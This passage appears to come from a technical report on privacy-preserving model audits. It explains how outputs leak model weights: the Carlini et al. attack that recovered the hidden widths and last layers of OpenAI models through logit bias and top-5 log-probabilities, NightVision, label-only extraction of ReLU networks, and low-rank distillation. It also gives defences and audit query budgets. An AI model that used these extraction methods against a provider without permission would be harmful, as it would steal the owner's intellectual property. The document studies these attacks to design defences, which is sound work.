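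The 32-layer classifier is far beyond these results. An earlier attack reached deeper networks in the style of VGG, but it worked on one layer at a time. Secure inference adds two more obstacles, lower precision and longer running time. The extraction of the eight-layer networks assumed 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the protocol software described earlier used 37 bits in its example. The auditor subtracts nearly equal outputs, so rounding errors can be larger than the difference between them. The auditor could take larger steps between queries, but these may cross another neuron's boundary. At Gazelle's 12.9 seconds per picture, 1.46 million queries would take 218 days if the parties ran them one after another.

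The owner's best protection is that the attack needs specially chosen inputs. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and the auditor may have to vary each one slightly around every critical point. An honest test set wouldn't contain these thousands of nearly identical pictures, but under secure inference the owner can't see whether the auditor is sending them. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* reports that, for these close relatives of ReLU networks, the 2025 attack takes about as much work however many scores each query returns. If this carries over to ReLU networks, returning only the few highest scores would help the owner little.

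An auditor can still use ordinary pictures to train its own model to imitate the logits. The copy may classify pictures nearly as well as the original, but its weights will be different. Jagielski and colleagues argued in 2020 that training alone is a fundamentally limited way to reproduce a network's exact outputs on every input.

### The last layer of a language model

Attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to large language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, list the reasons: language models contain attention and normalisation layers, usually don't use ReLU, are orders of magnitude larger, and return outputs of limited precision. Their inputs are also discrete tokens, which the auditor can't change by small amounts unless the protocol accepts the tokens' vectors directly. But the last layer is linear and has far more outputs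 than inputs.

Let *h* be the hidden width, *l* the size of the vocabulary and *g* the hidden vector that the model computes from a prompt. The logits are

*z* = *W* *g*

where *W* is the last layer's table of weights, with *l* rows and *h* columns. Whatever the prompt, *z* is a combination of the same *h* columns. The logit vectors have *l* entries, but they all lie in a space of at most *h* dimensions.

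A model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 shows what the auditor can do with this. Suppose that the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and that the auditor sends three prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The logits for C are exactly twice those for A minus those for B. The logits for every further prompt would also be a linear combination of those for A and B, so the auditor concludes that the hidden width is 2.

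The auditor also learns a good deal about *W*. The logits for A and B give each token a pair of numbers: (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). These pairs are related to one another in the same way as the rows of *W*, though they aren't the rows themselves. The third pair is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second.

In general, the auditor writes *n* logit vectors side by side as the columns of a table *Q*. If *H* is the table of the corresponding hidden vectors, then

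*Q* = *W* *H*

The rank of *Q*, which is the number of its columns that don't follow from the others, can't exceed *h*. It equals *h* if the columns of *W* are independent and the prompts produce *h* independent hidden vectors. The auditor can then take *h* independent columns of *Q*, which together make up *W* *G* for some invertible *h* × *h* matrix *G*. It can't determine *G* from the logits, because

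*W* *g* = (*W* *G*)(*G*⁻¹ *g*)

A model with the last layer *W* *G* and hidden vectors *G*⁻¹ *g* would give exactly the same outputs.

For the example language model, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000. The first 4,096 logit vectors can all be independent, but the next one has to be a combination of them. Because of rounding, the computed logits never fit this pattern exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculate the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. With 4,200 vectors, the auditor should see 4,096 substantial values followed by about a hundred tiny ones. *Q* then has 134 million entries, which an ordinary workstation can process.

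*W* has about 131 million entries, and *G* has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. The logits therefore fix all but 16.8 million of the numbers in *W*, or about 87% of them. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle halve the remaining uncertainty, but they know of no efficient way to do it.

They tested the method on open models. For LLaMA 7B, which has the same hidden width and vocabulary as the example, they found a width of 4,096, give or take 2. After they aligned the recovered table with the real one using the best *G*, the typical error per weight was 0.00008, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model. The only clear miss was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 dimensions instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757.

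The auditor can learn little from this argument about the 32-layer image classifier, because its vectors of 100 logits span at most 100 dimensions, and the last hidden layer of such a network is often wider than that.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues also attacked five of its commercial models as they stood on 1 January 2024. OpenAI didn't return full logits, but users could see the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The attackers biased four tokens at a time enough to push them into the top five, alongside the token that was already the most likely. They then subtracted the bias to get the four logits relative to that token. By repeating this for the whole vocabulary, they could recover one complete logit vector.

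| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked that the last two not be published. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy in the paper is to refuse queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities, because having both makes the attack ten times cheaper.

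These changes don't protect an owner who agrees to give an auditor full logits. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, reconstructing the logits four at a time would take 8,000 queries per vector, or 33.6 million for 4,200 vectors. The auditor in this example gets the same data from 4,200 evaluations.

### What an honest audit discloses

The rank argument works with any prompts whose hidden vectors point in enough different directions, and a varied set of test questions should easily meet this condition. Each generated token brings a new logit vector, so 42 answers of 100 tokens each are enough for the example model. Even if an auditor only wants to measure how often the model gives dangerous advice, anyone who later obtained the auditor's files could calculate the hidden width and the span of the last layer.

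A shorter audit discloses less. If the auditor asks 1,000 multiple-choice questions and receives one logit vector for each, it learns that the width is at least 1,000 and sees a 1,000-dimensional part of the span. At BumbleBee's 832 seconds per token, collecting 4,200 vectors one after another would take 40 days. But a transformer can compute logits at every position of a prompt. OpenAI's interface once returned log-probabilities for the prompt's own tokens, and if an audit protocol returned full logits at those positions, two prompts of 2,100 tokens each would yield all 4,200 vectors. An owner should make sure the protocol outputs logits only at the positions the audit needs.

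The auditor already knows the hidden width unless the owner has kept the architecture secret, but what it learns about *W* is new either way. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, which makes up about 2% of the model's weights in the example. But they suggest that knowing the layer could make other attacks more effective, and that changes in it could reveal how a company fine-tunes its models.

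The auditor could also use the span to check an owner's claim to be presenting the same model at a second audit. If the claim is true, the new logit vectors should fall within the span from the first audit. Vectors from a model with an unrelated last layer almost certainly wouldn't. This check would miss an owner who replaced only the earlier layers.

An owner can disguise the width and still return a score for every token. Carlini and colleagues describe adding dummy columns to *W* and feeding them small random numbers, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. The auditor then recovers a larger span that still contains the true one. Adding enough noise to the logits would stop the attack but make the model less accurate. A more thorough remedy is to split the last layer in two, with a non-linear step and more than 32,000 values between the halves. The second half alone would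 then have over a billion weights, about eight times as many as the whole layer has now.

### Learning more than the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer. Research from 2025 instead focuses on learning the model's behaviour over whole texts without recovering its weights.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a much larger table of logits. Each row stands for the beginning of a text, such as "The capital of France", and each group of columns for a continuation, such as "is the city of". The entries are the next-token logits after the two are joined. If there is no continuation, this is the transpose of the earlier table *Q*, and its rank is at most *h*. For longer continuations, the last layer gives no reason to expect a low rank, because the model processes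 the joined text through all its layers.

Yet the tables they built for OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models were all close to low rank. For OLMo-7b, the *i*-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to *i*^−0.536. With any decay faster than *i*^−0.5, a fixed rank can approximate the table to a given accuracy however large the table grows. In an untrained OLMo-1b, the singular values fell as *i*^−0.374, too slowly for this to hold. The low-rank structure appeared early in training.

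In one experiment, researchers generated 15-token continuations of a prompt by combining OLMo-1b's logits on other prompts made of randomly shuffled tokens. The continuations clearly drew on the original prompt, and the predictions were closer to the real model's than an earlier training checkpoint's were. However, to find the right combination, the researchers first had to query the model on the original prompt followed by random text.

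If the table has a rank of exactly *d*, a much simpler model can produce the same texts. It keeps a state *x* of *d* numbers and updates it with every token:

*x*ₜ = *A*ₜ *x*ₜ₋₁

Here *A*ₜ is a *d* × *d* matrix that depends on the token and its position, and another matrix turns the state into logits. Golowich and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn such a model from polynomially many logit queries. The simple model can still be large. If *d* were 4,096, the matrices for 32,000 tokens at a single position would hold 537 billion numbers, about 80 times the number of weights in the example language model.

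Real models have only approximately low rank, and in December 2025 Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, extended the result to that case. Their algorithm works roughly like this:

1. For each position in a text, it picks a set of beginnings whose rows can be combined to approximate the rows of most others.
2. It samples texts from the target model and tries to predict the logits along the way from these combinations.
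3. If a prediction fails on some continuation, it adds that continuation to the ones it checks and starts again.
4. When all the predictions pass, it stops and can generate texts without the target model.

Each failure reveals a new direction in a space of *d* dimensions, so there can be only about *d* failures per position. The algorithm relies on logits because texts alone aren't enough in general. Even a model with a logit rank of 2 can contain a pattern that nobody can learn efficiently from samples, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

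The theorem covers texts of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *l*. It promises a copy whose distribution over texts differs from the original's by at most ε in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most on the order of

*T*¹³ *d*⁴ *l*⁴ / ε⁴

For 20-token texts, a rank of 100, the vocabulary of 32,000 and an ε of 0.1, this comes to about 10⁴⁷. That is an upper limit, which a better algorithm or analysis might lower greatly, but it is not evidence that anyone could copy a large model this way today.

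The theorem also assumes a much better low-rank approximation than is possible for real models. The average error in the logits has to shrink faster than *d*^−9.5 as the rank *d* grows. In OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that it shrinks roughly like *d*^−0.1. A tenfold increase in rank would have to cut the error by a factor of about three billion, but in this model it cuts the error by about a fifth. They list closing this gap as an open problem.

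A simplified version of the algorithm does work on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The rank-4,000 model that the algorithm learned from it produces readable if clumsy sentences, such as one about "a big house, where a family lived in the house". The example language model has more than 800 times as many parameters as TinyStories-8M.

This algorithm would need more than the ordinary test questions that are enough for the rank argument. Many of its queries join the beginning of one sampled text to the end of another, with an arbitrary token in between, so an auditor would have to send them deliberately.

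## Choosing what each query returns

The protocol can reduce the logits to a label, a few scores or a single bit while they are still in shares, then open only that result to the auditor. A smaller output makes it much harder to recover weights. It does less to prevent someone from copying a language model's abilities, because a copy can learn more from a few thousand written answers than from scores.

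### What each output supports

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a common scale with five kinds of output, from the label alone to all the raw logits. An audit can return other outputs too, because the two sides can agree on any function of the logits. The table gives the most bits that one evaluation can return if each score has 37 bits, as in the earlier software example.

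| The auditor receives | Image classifier | Language model | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits | 3,700 bits | 1.2 million bits | Anything that depends on the output |
| The top 20 scores and their labels | 880 bits | 1,040 bits | Calibration, near misses, top-20 accuracy |
| One log-probability | 37 bits | 37 bits | How likely the model finds a given answer |
| The label only | 7 bits | not usual | Accuracy, and which classes the model confuses |
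| Generated text | none | 15 bits per token | Harmful advice, reasoning, working code |
| Right or wrong | 1 bit | 1 bit | Accuracy, overall and for each group of inputs |

Calibration is the main reason to ask for scores. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the auditor can't check this from labels alone. Instead of returning all 100 logits, the protocol can compute the highest probability, compare it with nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and return only the range it falls in and whether the label was right, which takes fewer than five bits. The auditor then has to use the middle of each range as the model's confidence, which can be off by up to five percentage points.

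An owner might also start from the output its paying customers already get. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists Gemini and GPT-4 as returning the top 20 probabilities, and GPT-5 and Claude as returning none. An auditor given the same output as customers learns little that it couldn't learn by opening an account, unless the model is unreleased or the public version filters its answers.

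### Computing the output in shares

Returning all the logits takes no extra work, since the owner just sends its shares. Converting them to probabilities first adds work but hardly any protection. Each log-probability is the logit minus a constant shared by the whole vector, so the auditor can detect the logits' low rank almost as easily.

The parties find the label by running a knockout tournament among the shared logits. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 100 again and class A has a logit of 21, split into 51 for the auditor and 70 for the owner. Class B has a logit of 34, split into 80 and 54. Each party subtracts its share for B from its share for A, which gives the auditor 71 and the owner 16. These add up to 87, or −13, so B's logit is larger. Neither party sees the −13 or its sign. They compute the sign with the same kind of circuit as for ReLU, keep it in shares, and use it to pass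 the larger logit and its class number to the next round.

Picking the classifier's most likely class takes 99 comparisons in seven rounds, far fewer than the tens of thousands of ReLUs in one of its early layers. Picking the most likely of 32,000 tokens takes 31,999 comparisons in 15 rounds. A simple way to get the top 20 tokens is to run the tournament 20 times, giving each winner a very low score before the next run. This takes about 640,000 comparisons, more than the roughly 352,000 activation functions that the example language model computes per token in its feed-forward layers, so returning the top 20 could add noticeably to the running time.

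If the query should return only a right-or-wrong bit, the auditor enters the correct class as a second secret input. The two parties check whether it matches the class the model predicted and reveal only the result. The auditor still learns which pictures the model got wrong, so it can compare accuracy between groups of people, but it can't tell whether the model mistook a dog for a cat or for a truck.

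The parties can also return the log-probability of a token that the auditor chose in secret. The auditor enters a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for its token and zeros elsewhere, and the parties multiply each number by the matching shared log-probability and add up the results. The protocol must check that the list has this form, or the auditor could get weighted sums of the log-probabilities instead.

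To generate text, the parties pick a token, reveal it to the auditor, and use it as input for the next step. If they sample at random from the likely tokens, each party contributes a random number so that neither controls the choice. The parties can also keep the tokens secret-shared and reveal only the last part of the answer.

The parties can go further and reveal only the final audit score, so the auditor sees no per-query outputs. The auditor then can't use individual answers to find mistakes in its answer key, learn which kinds of input the model fails on, or notice if a technical fault spoiled part of the test.

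### How much top-K scores leave open

With top-K scores, the auditor knows the K highest scores and has to guess the rest. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculate how wrong the guess can be. Let *V* be the size of the vocabulary, τ the lowest score returned, and *Z*_A the sum of *e*ᶻ over all the scores *z* that the auditor receives. A hidden token can't score higher than τ, so its weight, before the weights become probabilities, lies between 0 and *e*^τ. The largest share of the total probability that all the hidden tokens together could have is therefore

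*U*_K = (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ / (*Z*_A + (*V* − *K*)*e*^τ)

Nie and colleagues prove that *U*_K is also the largest total variation distance between any two distributions that fit what the auditor saw. If *U*_K is 0, the auditor knows the distribution exactly, but if it is near 1, the auditor could be almost completely wrong about the distribution.

Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens and the auditor receives the top two, with weights of 8 and 1. Each of the four hidden tokens weighs at most 1, so *U*₂ = 4/(9 + 4), or about 0.31. If the protocol instead returns probabilities, such as 0.8 and 0.1, the auditor can subtract them from 1 to find that the hidden tokens have a total probability of exactly 0.1. With a large vocabulary, this hidden probability replaces *U*_K as the measure of what the auditor still does not know.

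The two measures differ greatly in practice. Nie and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, on 3,200 prompts. For *K* = 20, *U*_K averaged 0.908 for unnormalised scores, while the hidden probability averaged 0.176. *U*_K is higher because it covers the worst case, where all the hidden tokens tie with the 20th, which doesn't happen in a real model. Raising *K* to 100 lowered *U*_K only to 0.809.

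An owner who returns top-K scores therefore reveals less by leaving them unnormalised, but an auditor needs the probabilities to measure calibration. Unnormalised scores also protect less if the owner fine-tuned a public model, because the auditor can run the public model and assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden score by more than a set limit. Assuming a limit of 1 reduced the ambiguity at *K* = 20 from 0.908 to 0.492. But that assumption was wrong for this heavily fine-tuned model, in which at least one hidden score rose by more than 5 at 21% of the positions tested.

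These figures are for one position in one text. An auditor with many outputs could use the low rank of the logits to link those outputs and narrow down the hidden scores, and the proof doesn't cover this.

### Text can teach a copy more than scores

Knowing a model's probabilities is not the same as having its skills. Nie and colleagues made their test model by training Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They treated this gain as a private capability and tried to transfer it to a copy that started from the same public model. If *a* is accuracy, the share recovered is

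(*a*_copy − *a*_base) / (*a*_private − *a*_base)

One copy learned from the top-K scores on the maths questions, another from the full logits on the same questions, and a third from 2,000 worked answers that the private model had written. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model trained to write short programs.

| What the copy learned from | Maths skill recovered | Coding skill recovered |
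|---|---|---|
| Top-K scores | 12% | 46% |
| Full logits | 56% | 44% |
| Generated text | 96% | 100% |

The copy trained on full logits closed 99% of the gap between its probabilities and the private model's on general text, but it solved only 26.9% of the maths problems. Its training data contained the private model's next-token probabilities on the questions. The copy trained on text, which included the private model's worked solutions, solved 43.0%.

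For coding, the copy learned as much from top-K scores as from full logits, so the benefit of hiding scores depends on the skill. The experiment also made copying easy because the teacher and the copy were the same small model before training. An auditor trying to copy a large secret model would not have that advantage.

Even so, an owner shouldn't treat text as a safe replacement for logits. Text reveals much less about the weights, but it may reveal more of what the owner paid to teach the model. An auditor who receives full logits for every token of an answer gets both kinds of information, because the auditor can recover the text from the logits.

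If an audit only scores final answers, the parties can keep the reasoning in shares and open only the final number or a right-or-wrong bit. Judging by the maths result, the reasoning is the valuable part. This wouldn't suit an audit that has to read the reasoning, for example to see whether the model considers deceiving its user. At BumbleBee's 832 seconds per token, generating 2,000 answers of 100 tokens one after another would take more than five years. For now, slow protocols therefore protect models of this size whatever the parties open, but a faster protocol would remove that protection.

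### One log-probability per token

After researchers used log-probabilities and adjustable token scores to find the width of OpenAI's models, most providers restricted both features. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, show that an attacker can still estimate the width if each call returns one token and that token's log-probability. Their attack, NightVision, works like this:

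1. It searches for 20,000 prompts after which the model has no clear idea what comes next. Five random characters from scripts such as Braille or Hebrew, or from sets of symbols such as emoji, work well.
2. It asks the model to continue each prompt up to a million times, at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, and records every token with its log-probability.
3. It drops prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared at least once after every remaining prompt. The result is a full table of log-probabilities.
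4. It calculates the table's eigenvalues, which fall off more steeply beyond the hidden width, and rounds the estimate up to a multiple of 128.

The third step is necessary because the attacker can't choose which log-probability to see. It also increases the number of tokens the attack needs. For models with billions of parameters, NightVision needs more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the earlier attack.

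On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The error averaged 9% for mixture-of-experts models but reached 49% to 64% for the hardest models. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same hidden width as the example language model, even 800 billion tokens were too few for a reliable estimate.

No auditor could run NightVision through today's secure protocols. It uses 2 × 10¹¹ tokens at about 40 per call, which is about five billion calls. At 832 seconds each, those calls would take over 130,000 years.

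But an audit protocol can easily reveal more than the interfaces that NightVision attacks. If the auditor can choose which token's log-probability it receives, it can fill in the table without waiting for the right tokens to appear. For the example language model, a table of 4,200 prompts and 4,200 tokens takes 17.6 million evaluations, about 280 times fewer than NightVision's five billion. This is still 4,200 times as many as with full logits, and would take around 460 years with BumbleBee. To prevent this attack on a faster system, the owner could require the auditor to commit to its list of test answers beforehand, or return only the average log-probability of a whole answer.

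### Timing inside a secure protocol

NightVision also estimates a model's depth and size from the time it takes to respond to long prompts. Ellis and colleagues model this time as

*T* ≈ β*L*ℓ²*d* + α

where *L* is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and *d* the hidden width. The square comes from attention, which compares every token in the prompt with every other. The attacker first times open models with known dimensions to find α and β. It then times the target on prompts of several lengths, inserts the width from the first part of the attack, and solves for *L*. To get the total number of weights, it assumes that the layers have typical proportions.

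The estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller models. The Qwen3.5 models needed a different β from the others, so the attacker may also have to guess the target's model family.

Ellis and colleagues timed ordinary software, and their formula would need changes for a secure protocol, where the non-linear steps take most of the time. The number of softmax operations in attention still grows with *L*ℓ², but it depends on the number of attention heads instead of directly on the width. An auditor could measure new constants by running both sides of the same protocol on its own machines with open models.

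In most audits, the auditor would gain nothing from the timing, since it already knows the architecture. The timing matters if the owner has tried to hide the architecture. In a hybrid protocol, padding also disguises the timing, as long as the owner doesn't skip the dummy multiplications. If everything runs under homomorphic encryption, the auditor waits for a single reply, and the length of the wait could still reveal the model's approximate size.

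The owner can hide this by sending every reply after a fixed time. If a token takes 832 seconds, replying at 1,000 seconds would make the audit 20% longer. The fixed time has to depend on the prompt's length, which the owner knows anyway, or short prompts would take as long as the longest one. This works less well in a hybrid protocol, because the auditor can also count the messages.

### Recovering a classifier from labels

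Returning only labels doesn't protect simple models from being copied. An auditor can pick two inputs with different labels, test the point halfway between them, and keep halving the interval until it finds the decision boundary, where the label changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, and enough points on it determine the weights up to a common factor. Tramèr and colleagues found that this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. Another method trains a copy on the labels, queries the inputs on which the copy is least certain, and retrains it. With 827 queries, it produced copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. For linear models with several classes, near-perfect copies took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with scores.

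In a ReLU network, the decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. Take a network with two inputs that answers "dog" if *x*₂ > ReLU(2*x*₁ − 4) and "cat" otherwise. By halving intervals, the auditor finds these points on the decision boundary:

| *x*₁ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ where the label changes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The first two points lie on the line *x*₂ = 0 and the last two on *x*₂ = 2*x*₁ − 4. The lines meet at *x*₁ = 2, where the neuron switches on, so the auditor has found this value without seeing any scores.

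With more inputs, one bend only partly determines the neuron's boundary, so the attacker has to collect many bends and work out which ones belong to the same neuron. The attacker also has to find the neuron's sign, which is the side of the boundary on which the neuron is active. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first label-only attack that could in theory reproduce a ReLU network exactly, but finding the signs took exponential time.

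Carlini and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time a few weeks later. To find the target neuron's sign, their method starts at a bend in the decision boundary, walks along the boundary in both directions, and measures how far it gets before a neuron in a later layer switches. The walk is usually shorter on the side where the target neuron is active, so a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends settles the sign. They tested it on a network for small colour pictures with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons.

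This tested the individual steps, and an outsider could not have carried it out as an attack. The researchers calculated the slopes of the boundary from the model itself instead of measuring them with queries. They also assumed that every earlier layer had been recovered perfectly, and they left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they estimated at weeks.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack. The attacker could wait for the neuron to switch off, but this becomes exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper. They proposed recovering such neurons through the next layer instead.

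In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sped up the sorting. Sorting 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method. They also recovered the 2,550 filter weights in both convolutions of LeNet-5, a small classic image network, from labels alone. This took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, roughly 13 times the 164 million or so that an earlier attack using raw outputs had needed for the same layers.

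In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo completed the first label-only attack on trained deep networks that used only queries (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). Their sign test compares the directions of the two flat pieces that meet at each bend with the direction of the neuron's weights, so it needs no walking and can reuse the bends already collected. Given exact data, it found 506 of 510 signs in one network from 50 bends per neuron.

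The networks that they extracted completely are small, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 13,500 | 5.3 billion | About 390,000 |
| 6 | About 14,100 | 106 billion | About 7.5 million |

The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, so the test doesn't directly show how well the copies would classify real images.

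These results make authenticated shares more important for an owner who returns only labels. In Chen and Fan's results on ResNet-18, an auditor who shifts shares needs about 46 queries per parameter, while an auditor who follows the protocol needs hundreds of thousands even for a tiny network. At a hundredth of a second per query, far faster than any protocol described here, 5.3 billion queries would take about 20 months. The obstacles to attacks on logits also apply to label-only attacks, which nobody has shown to work on anything like the 32-layer classifier.

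Returning a right-or-wrong bit instead of the label would add little protection against this kind of attack. Near the boundary between dogs and cats, the auditor only needs to know whether the answer is "dog", and it can find out by entering "dog" as the correct class.

### Training data in the outputs

Outputs can also reveal what the owner trained the model on. A language model sometimes repeats emails, code or book passages from its training data word for word, so text alone can expose them to the auditor. An auditor who receives scores can also test whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Unusually high confidence about the record suggests that it was.

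Liu and colleagues show that membership inference and the repetition of training data are separate risks, although owners often treat a low success rate at membership inference as evidence that their model won't repeat its training data. Suppose a model completes a well-known passage correctly half the time, and would have done so 45% of the time without training on that copy. The small difference makes it hard to tell whether the copy was in the training data, but anyone who asks twice will probably get the passage. For the same reason, differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each record, doesn't by itself prevent a model from repeating a text.

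Liu and colleagues therefore measure how many attempts it would take to get a passage out. At each position, they look up the rank of the correct token among all the tokens the model could choose. If the person asking can control how the model picks tokens, the best possible chance of getting the token of rank *r* is about 1/*r*, because the model can be made to choose evenly among the top *r*. For a passage with ranks *r*₁, …, *r*ₗ, the chance of success in one attempt is at most

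1/(*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₗ)

A five-token passage whose tokens rank 1, 2, 1, 4 and 1 has at most a one-in-eight chance of being generated in a single attempt, and at most a 93% chance of being generated at least once in 20 attempts.

An owner can reduce this risk by fixing how the protocol picks tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, the same prompt will never produce this passage, because two of the passage's tokens aren't the most likely at their positions. An auditor who receives logits can pick tokens however it likes, so the restriction works only if the protocol returns no more than the generated text. The owner can also run the rank calculation on its most sensitive documents before the audit, since the calculation needs only one pass through the model per document.

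## Setting the number of queries

After agreeing on what each query returns, the owner and the auditor have to agree on how many queries the audit may use. The auditor needs enough for a reliable result, and the owner wants too few to extract the model. For a deep image classifier that returns only labels, one limit can satisfy both, because extracting the model takes thousands of times as many queries as an ordinary audit. A linear classifier has so few parameters that almost any useful audit uses enough queries to copy it. For a language model, whether a limit can satisfy both depends on what the two sides count.

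### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose that a model has a true accuracy of *p*, which is the share of all relevant inputs that it gets right. The auditor draws *n* inputs at random and measures an accuracy of *m*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|*m* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²)

If the auditor accepts a chance of at most δ, solving for *n* gives

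*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. For a margin of ±3 percentage points, ε is 0.03, so the auditor needs 3.689/(2 × 0.03²), or 2,050 questions. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy and any number of questions, so it usually asks for more than necessary. The common alternative treats *m* as normally distributed, which works well with a thousand questions unless the accuracy is very close to 0 or 100%:

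*n* ≥ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / ε²

An auditor who has no estimate of the model's accuracy has to assume the worst case, *p* = 0.5. If earlier tests suggest an accuracy of about 90%, far fewer queries are enough.

| Margin | Hoeffding | Normal, worst case | Normal, accuracy near 90% | Difference between two groups, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 2,050 | 1,068 | 385 | 8,198 |
| ±2 points | 4,612 | 2,401 | 865 | 18,446 |
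| ±1 point | 18,445 | 9,604 | 3,458 | 73,778 |

The last column is for an auditor who wants to know whether the model works equally well for two groups, such as men and women. Its numbers are four times those in the first column, because each group gets half of the queries and the sampling errors of both groups affect the estimated difference. The normal approximation again roughly halves these numbers, to 9,604 for ±2 points.

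To measure accuracy for each of *k* groups and be 95% sure that all *k* results are within the margin, the auditor replaces δ with δ/*k*, which increases the number of queries needed per group. With ten groups and a margin of ±2 points, the auditor needs 7,490 queries per group, or 74,900 in total. On a network like ResNet-18, which takes 65.6 seconds per image under SIMC 2.0, the audit would take 57 days. The auditor should sample each group separately. Sampling from the whole population would take about 150,000 queries to get 7,490 from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

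A calibration check has the same problem, since each confidence range acts as a group. Measuring each of ten ranges to within ±5 points takes 1,199 questions per range, or 11,990 in total if the model's answers happen to spread evenly across the ranges. The auditor can't arrange an even spread in advance because it doesn't know how confident the model will be.

Some audits look for a rare failure instead of estimating an average. If a model gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of cases, an auditor needs 2,995 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

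### Choosing the questions to save queries

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study whether an auditor can use fewer queries by choosing them strategically. They measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer, such as approving a loan. Estimating this difference to within ε by random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. They prove that for a linear classifier with *d* features, an auditor needs on the order of *d* or 1/ε² queries, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. This result assumes that the features of each group follow a known normal distribution.

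Their method uses the fact that a linear classifier's decision boundary is flat. After the auditor rescales the features so that a group is centred on zero and spreads equally in every direction, the group's approval rate depends only on how far the centre is from the boundary and which side it is on. The auditor queries the centre to find the side. Then it moves away from the centre along each feature in turn, halving intervals until it finds the value *m*ᵢ at which the label changes. The distance is

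*r* = 1 / √(1/*m*₁² + … + 1/*m*_d²)

If the model's decision changes at 1.5 on one feature and at 2 on the other, the distance from the centre to the decision boundary is 1.2. In a standard normal distribution, 88.5% of the values are below 1.2, so if the model approves someone at the centre, it approves 88.5% of the group.

By Yan and Zhang's formula, auditing a classifier with 20 features takes about 550 queries per group for a margin of one point. About 1,100 queries are therefore enough to estimate the difference between two groups to within two points, whereas random sampling needs 18,446 for the same precision. With 784 features, their method needs about 32,000 queries per group, and random sampling takes fewer queries.

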